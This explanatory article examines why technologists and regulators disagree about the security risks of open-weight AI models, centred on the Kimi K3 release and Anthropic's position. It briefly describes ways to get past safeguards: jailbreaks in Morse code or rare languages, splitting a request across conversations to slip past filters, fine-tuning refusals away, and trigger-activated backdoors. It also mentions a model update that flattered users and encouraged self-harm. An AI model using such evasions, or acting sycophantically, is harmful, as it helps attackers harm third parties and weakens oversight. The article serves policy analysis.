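# Why technologists and regulators disagree about the security risks of open-weight AI models

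## What changes when a model's weights are published

Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight AI model because its developer has published its weights. These are the numbers, learned in training, that the model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an app, a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

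In mid-July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its large language model Kimi K3 only as a hosted service, but promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July. According to 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, the complete weights appeared that day on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The model's capabilities had not changed, but Moonshot no longer decided who used it or what safeguards applied.

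Informed people disagree about whether that loss of control makes the world less secure, and the dispute is often described as one between technologists and regulators. Technologists are people who build, study, secure or deploy AI systems, from model developers to academic researchers. Regulators, in the broad sense, are public bodies that make, apply or inform rules on AI. They include legislatures, enforcement agencies and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and advises government but does not issue licences.

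The division between technologists and regulators is only rough, because each group also disagrees internally. By late July 2026, 133 organisations had signed an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed, though both keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Public bodies also differ, at least in emphasis. India's minister for electronics and information technology called "responsible openness" of models essential in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting Singapore organised, stresses that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are out. Some people from the two groups also work together.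 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out sixteen unsolved technical problems, and its team includes staff of both Hugging Face and the UK institute.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture". The architecture is the plan of the calculation, and the weights are the numbers that fill it in. The model K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes (快刀青衣, 2026, *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*). A programmer can read source code line by line and see what it does, but K3's files contain enormous tables of numbers that are very hard to inspect. It is still fairly easy to change a downloaded model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which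 means training it further on new examples, because this doesn't require understanding what any particular number is for.

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but most do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to release all the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* justifies this exception by citing medical AI, where the law may allow developers to train on patient records but forbid sharing them. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not meet it, while a handful of mostly research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, did. Mozilla's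 *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about training data that the definition requires.

Closed models also vary in how much access outsiders get. Some developers give none, some offer a chat app, and some let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines.

### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone wants a model to write malware that locks a company's files for ransom. On a well-defended hosted service, they first need an account. The provider can check who they are, or at least tell which requests come from the same customer. The request then passes through an input filter, typically a separate program that classifies messages and blocks the dangerous ones. If it gets through, the model may refuse, because developers train models to turn down requests like this. If the model complies,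 an output filter can stop the answer before it reaches the user. The provider also keeps records, looks for suspicious patterns across requests, and can ban the account.

None of these layers is reliable alone. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes several kinds, such as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data. It cites one crowd-sourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Users can also split a task across conversations. In the report's example, a would-be car thief asks in one conversation how to reach an ignition switch and in another which wires must touch. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to block either question. Monitoring is a good addition to filters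 because a provider that holds both conversations under one account has a chance of connecting them.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware without an account. Nobody else sees their requests, and nobody can ban them. The developer may have published filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. The model may still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but the user can keep trying jailbreaks undetected or fine-tune the refusals away. They may not need to do this themselves, because other people have already released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

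| Layer | Developer's hosted service | Private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Provider can require them | None |
| Input filter | Provider runs it | Runs only if the user wants it |
| Model's trained refusal | Present, but open to jailbreaks | Present at download; the user can jailbreak it or train it away |
| Output filter | Provider runs it | Runs only if the user wants it |
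| Monitoring across requests | Provider can do it | None by the developer |
| Ban | Provider can close the account | None; licence terms may forbid the use, but the developer cannot see it |

Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection remains after the weights are published, though experiments have produced conflicting results about how well it works. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Defences outside the model also remain. The company in the example still has its backups and security staff, and extortion is still a crime.

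Many people use open-weight models through a hosting platform instead of running a private copy. 张 counted six outside platforms that had K3 working on the day of its release, and NVIDIA (2026) offers it as a trial service under its own terms. These hosts can filter and log requests and ban customers' accounts. But each host sets its own rules, and a user who dislikes them can switch to another host or run the model privately. Safeguards on closed models can also be weakened, though to a lesser extent. Researchers have weakened a model's refusals through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell, but the provider still sees the training data and can keep its filters running.

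### Three problems with one name

Much of the argument over open weights is about "vulnerabilities", and people use the word for three quite different things.

A security risk can mean a weakness in a model's safeguards, such as a working jailbreak. The people at risk are mostly third parties, such as a company whose files an attacker locks. Publishing a model's weights makes these weaknesses easier to study and exploit. It can also affect closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, away from the provider's monitoring.

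It can also mean a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker into an ordinary program such as a browser or a web server. Such flaws long predate AI, but they belong in this debate because models have become good at finding them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries could improve or weaken security, depending on whether the software's maintainers find a flaw in time to fix it before criminals use it to break in.

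Finally, it can mean a danger to whoever runs the model. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound code except when a certain phrase appears, and an organisation that downloaded it could not easily spot this by looking at the weights. The files distributed with the weights can also be dangerous. The loading instructions on the Hugging Face page for K3, from Moonshot AI, include the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows program code supplied with the model to run on the user's computer. The setting is routine for models with an unusual design and is no sign of anything wrong with K3, but anyone who uses it is trusting whoever controls the repository.

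That trust gets harder to justify as models pass from one developer to another. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 of them from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Casper and colleagues warn that when many developers modify a model in turn, any one of them could insert harmful behaviour, and it becomes harder to determine who was responsible.

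The claim that open models are safer because more people can look for vulnerabilities might be true of jailbreaks but false of backdoors, and evidence about either is of little use in judging flaws in web servers. Likewise, if a model agrees to write malware in a test, that is a reason to worry about what its users might do with it, but a hospital can't use the result to judge whether the model is safe to run on the hospital's servers.

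### Repairing a model and patching software

The word "patch" is also ambiguous. It can mean correcting a model or correcting ordinary software, and publishing weights affects the two differently.

Model repair means correcting a weakness in a model or its safeguards after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because the model ran on its own service. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases, and the old copies will keep working even if OpenAI publishes a better version.

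Outsiders can repair an open-weight model themselves, but they can repair a closed one only if its developer sells fine-tuning. Which repairs they can make to an open-weight model depends on what else the developer released. For fixing a buggy AI system, the Open Source Initiative lists the software that prepared the data, the training software, the parameters and all the training data that the developer can legally share. With the parameters alone, a user can fine-tune the model to remove a fault or put filters around it, but cannot remove whatever caused the fault and retrain the model.

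Software patching means writing a fix for a vulnerability, distributing it, and getting it installed on the affected machines. An open or closed model may find the flaw and even draft the fix. The fix changes the vulnerable software, such as a browser or web server, and leaves the model unchanged.

People also have different incentives to update software and models. A software patch protects the machine it is installed on, so most owners want it, even if many are slow to install it. An update that improves a model's refusals protects other people from the user, so someone who downloaded the model to write malware has no reason to install it. It is therefore consistent to believe both that nobody can reliably repair open-weight models after release and that these models help defenders patch software faster.

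### What it takes to run the largest models

Anyone may download K3, but few have the hardware to run it. The instructions for the model from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, specify at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines to handle real traffic (vLLM's *Kimi K3*). 快刀青衣 reports that the official recommendation is 64 or more accelerator chips, which cost about 17 million yuan (well over 2 million US dollars) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can provide. 张 puts the lowest entry price at 2 million yuan. The estimates probably differ because the lower one is for running the model at all, and the higher one is for running it for many users at a decent speed.

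The memory requirement explains most of this. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", which are blocks of parameters. Only 16 of them process any given token (a word or word fragment), which reduces the amount of calculation. But the next token may require any of the experts, so all of them have to be kept in fast, expensive memory.

Most people who want to use K3 will therefore pay a host, such as Moonshot, which charges 15 dollars per million tokens of output. These users again need an account, and the host can monitor what they do. The cost of hardware keeps an amateur with a laptop from running K3 privately, but it is much less of an obstacle to a government or a well-funded criminal group. Renting machines from a cloud company avoids the purchase price. The cloud company knows who its customer is but does not necessarily see what the customer asks the model.

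Smaller models can run on cheaper hardware, but they are less capable. Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top on a widely used index of model ability, and that the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below. Those gaps are large, but the top score keeps rising, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Developers also keep publishing strong models of many sizes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one in October from the French company Mistral at roughly a third of K3's size. The models a person can run privately on modest equipment are therefore well short of the frontier, but better than what the same equipment could run a year earlier.

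## The case that open weights improve security

Supporters of open-weight models generally accept that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it, but they argue that such models still make the world more secure. Their best-known statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely, which the chipmaker NVIDIA posted on 24 July. It began with 25 signatories, including the open-weight developers Meta and Mistral, the security company CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 270 by 3 August. In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was also lobbying lawmakers on the issue (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

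Only two of the letter's ten paragraphs are mainly about security, and most of the others are about competition and economic growth. The security paragraphs start with a concession. The signatories call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", because the original developer cannot control weights after release, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think prohibition is the wrong response. Their argument, together with what their allies have written elsewhere, comes down to six claims:

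- Outsiders can inspect and test a model that they can download.
- Many teams find and fix more faults than one team does.
- Defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use.
- Closed services are not safe either, since people can breach or misuse them.
- Dependence on a few providers creates single points of failure.
- Governments should restrict models in response to demonstrated harm, and not because they assume closed systems are safer.

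These claims are independent of each other. Someone could doubt that crowds of volunteers will ever fix a language model and still think a country's hospitals shouldn't depend on two or three companies.

### What outsiders can learn from a downloaded model

People testing a closed model can usually do little more than send it inputs and read its outputs, while people with the weights can also see every number the model computes. A researcher studying how easily users could persuade a hosted model to comply with dangerous requests has to try one wording after another, and the provider may close the account. With the weights, the researcher can calculate how much each small change to the input would raise the chance that the model complies, then pursue the most promising changes. Access to weights allows stronger test attacks, according to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who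 use open models.

Open weights also allow more thorough interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal calculations represent. A researcher might record those calculations while the model refuses some requests and accepts others, look for a consistent difference, and then change the relevant numbers to see whether the refusals stop. Ordinary hosted services don't offer this access.

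*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers can attack an open-weight model with the same public tools that real attackers would use, and that other researchers can check a developer's claims. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. People who mainly study the dangers of open weights also accept much of this. Casper and colleagues, whose paper catalogues unsolved risk problems, list safety and security research among the clear benefits of open release.

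Some advocates claim more than testing can show. The guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) suggests that auditors with access to the weights can confirm that a model will not, for example, put backdoors into the code it writes. Auditors may well catch a model doing this, but they can't show that it never will, because a model that does so only in response to a certain phrase will pass every test that leaves the phrase out. Access to the weights is still valuable. A hospital that downloads a model can test it on its own cases for as long as it likes, and the version it tested won't change unless the hospital changes it.

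### The comparison with open-source software

*Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), a letter from the Linux Foundation, opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who let anyone study and modify their programs when many companies thought software needed tight control. It cites estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial codebases now contain open-source components. The foundation attributes this success to anyone being able to inspect the code and fix its flaws, and it expects the same of open models.

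With ordinary software, someone typically reads the code or tests the program, traces a flaw to particular lines, and reports it. The maintainers then write new lines, check them, and publish an update for everyone. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes how his project does this in *Responsibility follows control*. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

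Even for software, openness does not automatically improve security, because publishing code lets more people look for flaws but does not ensure that anyone will. In March 2024, a flaw in Ray, an open-source program for running AI workloads, exposed thousands of companies to attackers who could steal credentials and take control of servers. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* uses this case to illustrate the risks of open projects, where often no single organisation is responsible for security. The institute also thinks that flaws in closed systems may stay hidden longer because fewer people look for them.

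The comparison with open-source software fits model weights less well, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. A researcher might discover that a model will explain how to make a weapon if the request is in Morse code, but can't trace the fault to a particular line. Current interpretability methods only partly explain how the weights produce a model's behavior.

Repair is harder for the same reason. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of better behaviour, which may also change how it answers unrelated questions. When two teams correct different faults in a program, the maintainers can usually accept both changes, but combining the results of two teams' fine-tuning is much less dependable. So while it is quite plausible that many teams find more faults in a model than one team does, there is much less support for the claim that they fix more.

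The comparison does hold for the software around a model. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a format for storing weights without any code that could run on the user's machine, and has offered it to a foundation that looks after shared AI software. Much of the alliance's work is on harnesses, the software that determines what information a model receives and what actions it can take. A harness is ordinary code, so outsiders can read and correct it. But a company can publish a harness and keep the model's weights private. When the alliance launched in July, SpaceXAI had already published the code of its Grok Build coding agent but only planned to publish the Grok weights.

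Advocates can reasonably reply that open weights can improve security even if weights don't resemble source code. A closer comparison might be a compiled program, the form in which most people receive commercial software. Its machine instructions are very hard to read, yet security researchers learn a great deal by running the program, taking it apart and altering it. They could learn far less if it ran only on its maker's computers. Access to weights helps testing, interpretability research and private use in the same way, even though nobody fully understands what the weights mean.

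### Tools for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face responded later that month with an essay, *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It attributes Mythos's success to a system that combines the model with a lot of computing power, training data about software, purpose-built tools and some autonomy. Others can build similar systems, so Hugging Face expects them to spread. It also thinks smaller models could achieve comparable results more cheaply if security experts design the systems around them.

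Hugging Face describes software security as a race with four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response, and getting the patch to users. A company that keeps its code private must do most of this alone, while open projects can spread the work across a community. Secrecy also protects private code less than it used to, because AI can increasingly help attackers work out what a compiled program does. Hugging Face is particularly worried about old software in devices that nobody maintains any longer.

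Much of this argument, though good, is about open *code*. Open-weight and closed models can both look for flaws in open-source programs and in a company's private code. Hugging Face makes a similar jump when it recommends AI agents that need human approval for certain steps. It argues that approval means little unless people can see what the agent did and why. Open harnesses and detailed logs would help with that, but they would help just as much with a closed model. Publishing the weights would add only what interpretability research can extract from them.

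Open weights directly affect who has capable models and where they can run them. Defenders handle material they would rather not send to another company, such as private code, customer records and details of unfixed flaws. If they run a model on their own machines, they don't have to rely on a closed provider's promise to keep this material confidential.

An organisation using an open-weight model also doesn't have to convince anyone that it is a defender. Providers of closed models try to block hacking, but requests for legitimate security work can look the same. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that these safeguards can stop people from using a model to find and fix security holes in third-party systems. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 after closed ones refused to help it analyse an intrusion. Providers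 can make exceptions for approved organisations, but a small hospital is unlikely to be on the list, and the think tank ORF Middle East objects that such lists "cannot anticipate who will be attacked next".

The experience of CrowdStrike (2026), which signed the letter, supports using open and closed models for different jobs. The company fine-tuned an open-weight model to translate plain-language questions into the language its analysts use to search security data. The model produced valid queries 96% of the time and beat the closed models that CrowdStrike tested. But the company's most striking result in finding vulnerabilities came from closed models, including an early version of Mythos. Running in CrowdStrike's harness, they produced more than 2,400 findings across 43 products within days. In the company's tests, a generic setup gave false alarms nearly 80% of the time, and its own harness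 reduced this to about 20%. CrowdStrike was reporting on its own products, but it had no obvious reason to flatter closed models in an announcement about open ones.

False alarms also affect the cost. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, an open-weight model saves its user the provider's fees but adds the cost of hardware, engineering and checking results. A cheap model could cost more overall if it reports many flaws that aren't real. The most credible near-term uses, according to the paper, are specific tasks such as sorting through possible flaws, drafting patches, or analysing private code that can't be sent outside the organisation.

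The evidence that defenders benefit from open weights is fairly strong. The evidence that they benefit more than attackers do is weaker, and the argument depends on that claim. The signatories assume that attackers already use advanced AI. If attackers can already get equally good models elsewhere, a new open release mostly helps defenders catch up. If they can't, the release gives both groups the new ability, and the outcome depends on which uses it faster. Anthropic, which did not sign, rejects the claim that openness reliably favours defenders, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

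### Closed services and single points of failure

The signatories are clearly right that closed models aren't safe by default. Criminals can steal weights or hijack accounts, and ordinary users can find jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A theft could also combine the drawbacks of open and closed models, because the thieves would have a copy while most defenders had none.

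But this shows only that closed models carry risks, and the dispute is about whether open or closed models carry more. The AI Frontiers essay argues for openness but concedes that, all else equal, open models are more susceptible to misuse than closed ones. It also accepts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and access limits measurably reduce several kinds of risk. It criticises policymakers for relying too heavily on these measures and neglecting other defences, such as payment checks by banks and controls on the ingredients of weapons.

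The argument about single points of failure is stronger and has a recent example. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). For over two weeks, anyone who had built their defences around either model had to do without it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage, but they were less capable.

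An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that the episode made it reasonable for the letter's signatories to worry about government limits. Brookings notes that a model running on a local device also keeps working when the cloud service or the connection to it goes down.

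An official who believes a model is dangerous will see the same facts differently. In June the government was able to take two models away from everyone within hours. Whether or not that was right, it could not have done so if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. No model can satisfy both a customer who wants nobody to be able to switch it off and a government that wants that power.

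Open weights also don't remove every single point of failure. Few organisations can run the largest models themselves, so most will still depend on a host. They can switch hosts, but that won't fix a fault in the model itself. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications depend on a few open models, a shared flaw can make many of those applications fail together, and the publisher can't correct it for everyone at once.

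### When to restrict a release

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Their letter does not use the phrase "marginal risk", which means the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. ComplexDiscovery, in its account of the letter, traces that concept to a 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. The two standards can lead to different conclusions. If criminals use an open-weight model for a fraud they could have carried out just as well with a closed one, the harm is demonstrated but the marginal risk is about zero. A new model that would make a major attack much easier has a high marginal risk, but no demonstrated harm until someone uses it that way.

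The AI Frontiers essay gives the fullest defence of waiting for evidence. It argues that policymakers should consider how confident they are in an estimate of harm, as well as how likely and how bad the harm would be. It reasons that we wouldn't accept limits on electricity or the web because of a speculative projection, and that capable AI may become just as essential. The essay would therefore permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures can't reduce it enough. It would still allow governments, if necessary, to require independent tests before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

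Part of this defence is out of date. The essay's claim that the best models offered bad actors only "negligible advantages" dates from August 2025, some eight months before Mythos. The principle of waiting for harm doesn't depend on that claim, but it makes sense only when a government can correct its mistake afterwards, and a government can't recall published weights.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert argues that the debate pays too much attention to the decision to publish a model, and that everyone involved should answer for their own choices. A developer controls how it trains and tests a model and whether it releases it. A site like Hugging Face controls which files it checks and what it tells people about their origin. Whoever builds a product controls what data the model can reach and which actions need human approval, and users control whether they misuse it. Buytaert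 compares this to how responsibility is divided for cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for accidents. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the people who gave it permission to do so could have prevented the loss, whether the model was open or closed. The approach works less well for deliberate misuse. A criminal with a private copy has nearly full control over how it is used, so holding the criminal responsible is right in principle. But that doesn't help much if nobody can find them, and the signatories concede that altered versions are hard to trace.

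Buytaert accepts that publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over a model. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he thought it was only a matter of time. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparably serious, and he explicitly excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. Under his test, a government probably couldn't block a model that merely helped many small criminals attack many small companies, and the victims would have to rely on their own security and the police.

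## The case that open release creates risks that cannot be undone

People who urge caution about open weights mostly accept the benefits that supporters describe, but they worry about what happens when a developer misjudges a model. They argue that some abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pandemic virus, could cause severe harm. A developer that discovers such an ability in a closed model can still monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model, which can last indefinitely, and users can remove the refusals trained into them. They conclude that a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay, because the developer can't reverse it.

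The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI acknowledges many of the benefits that supporters describe, and some of its own safety research requires access to weights. But it concludes that open release of models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer can never regain control.

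The models most capable at hacking have so far been closed, and AISI estimated that the open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind. AISI says this delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for flaws and fix them before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

People can easily overstate this argument. Delaying a release can also do permanent damage. If criminals break into a hospital in March, a model released in June comes too late to prevent it, even if it would have found the flaw they used. Waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to learn more about the model or build defences. The danger from a published model may also fade, although the model itself lasts forever. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in today's web servers becomes less useful to criminals as owners patch those servers.

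Still, the argument that open release is irreversible is a good answer to people who would wait for demonstrated harm before restricting anything. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They accept that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but they don't take this as evidence of safety, because the first clear sign that a model is too dangerous to publish might come after its publication.

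### Which models the argument covers

The permanence of a release matters only if the model can do serious harm, so the argument gives no reason to restrict models that can't, such as a small translation model. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they object to treating them all as one category. They don't think developers must withdraw the models already in circulation, many of which a credible standard might rate as low-risk.

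Evidence that users can remove a model's refusals doesn't show that the model is dangerous. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. This is alarming, but to judge how much the answer would help a real attacker, we would need to know whether it was correct, whether it went beyond what is available in a library, and whether a novice could follow it.

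Some people who build frontier models think truly dangerous open models are close. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that within 18 months open models could have the hacking abilities of today's best systems and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He stressed that future closed models would bring risks too. Hassabis is well placed to make this forecast, but his company sells closed models.

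### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of caution. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day K3's weights appeared.

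He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He also opposed a narrower ban that some US officials were reportedly considering, which would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would shield American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

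Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Two of his three proposals mainly address this fear. They would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

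Open weights matter more to his second fear, which is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open-weight models are potentially riskier here because they are hard to safeguard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He proposes requiring safety tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release. He would use the tests to determine whether a particular open model adds risk, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one way to make open models safer.

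Amodei agreed with much of the open letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their technology. He read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely in each case. But the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they never said outright that defenders would gain more than attackers. Their security argument still depends on something close to that claim about defenders, so Amodei was right to challenge it.

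### Why biology may favour attackers

Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

Once the maintainers of a web server have written a patch, they can offer it to every owner almost immediately, and copying it costs nothing, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, be manufactured and then reach billions of people. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June, Anthropic (2026) adds that a released pathogen copies itself, spreads from person to person and evolves. A small attack can therefore become a large one without any more work by the attacker, and the pathogen may adapt to the countermeasures. If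 defenders have the same model as the attackers, it may help them design a vaccine sooner, but it can't do much to speed up manufacturing and distribution.

The argument holds only if a model removes whatever currently stops people from making such weapons. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on the subject, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. RAND was much more worried, but both reports found that AI could not yet fully automate creating a biological threat and that the work still took substantial expertise. Models have improved a lot since then, so the reports are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

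An attacker also needs physical materials, and governments can make these harder to get without restricting any model. Anthropic's framework recommends that governments require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for hazardous sequences and verify the customers who request them. It also recommends better disease surveillance and stockpiles of reusable respirators. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, but many take years to put in place, and a dangerous model could come out first.

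One example is enough to refute the claim that wide access *necessarily* favours defenders, but not to show that it favours attackers in general. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about viruses and still think that publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws but useless for biology would do more good than harm.

### Bans, delays, staged access and tests

Proposals for caution differ a great deal in what they would do with the weights, though people often describe any such proposal as a ban.

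| Measure | What happens to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may lawfully publish, or in some versions use, any model in the category | The reported idea of barring US companies from Chinese open-weight models |
| Delay | The developer publishes them later | OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests |
| Staged access | Some people get access first; others may get it later or never | The verified downloads that Özcan and colleagues propose |
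| Testing before release | The developer publishes them if the results are acceptable | Amodei's proposal for all sufficiently capable models |

A mandatory test can amount to a ban on a particular model if the government can block models that fail, even though other open-weight models remain legal. Amodei's July statement doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he has also called for a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Anthropic's June framework is more tentative. It says there should ultimately be some way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it offers several options, including one in which the agency must first persuade a court. So Anthropic is telling the truth when it says it doesn't want to ban open-weight models as a category, but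 its proposals could still stop an open developer from publishing a particular model.

In extreme cases, the framework would let the agency order a developer to restrict access to a model it had already deployed. This would hardly work on open models, because their developers could do little more than take down their own download pages, whereas a closed developer could comply the same day. With open models, nearly everything depends on testing and making the right decision before release. When AISI announced that it would test K3, it planned to wait until the weights were public. It could still use the results to warn defenders, but they would come too late to affect whether Moonshot published the weights.

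*Beyond the Binary* gives the most detailed case for staged access. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before they release a model more openly, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Full open release might remain appropriate for most systems. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would let only vetted researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The most dangerous models might never become public, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without them.

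The proposal leaves the thresholds to AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, so nobody could yet use it to decide whether to publish a given model. Whoever runs a sandbox can close it, but a vetted download is reversible only while every recipient keeps the files secure, because one leak turns it into an open release. Sandboxes avoid this problem by giving up much of what people want from open weights, including private use. That may suit a university studying how a model works, but it would be less attractive to a hospital that wants to analyse an intrusion on its own machines.

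### Whether equal tests are fair to open developers

Like Amodei, Hassabis wants the same tests for open and closed models. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models wherever they come from. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests before deploying them in the United States.

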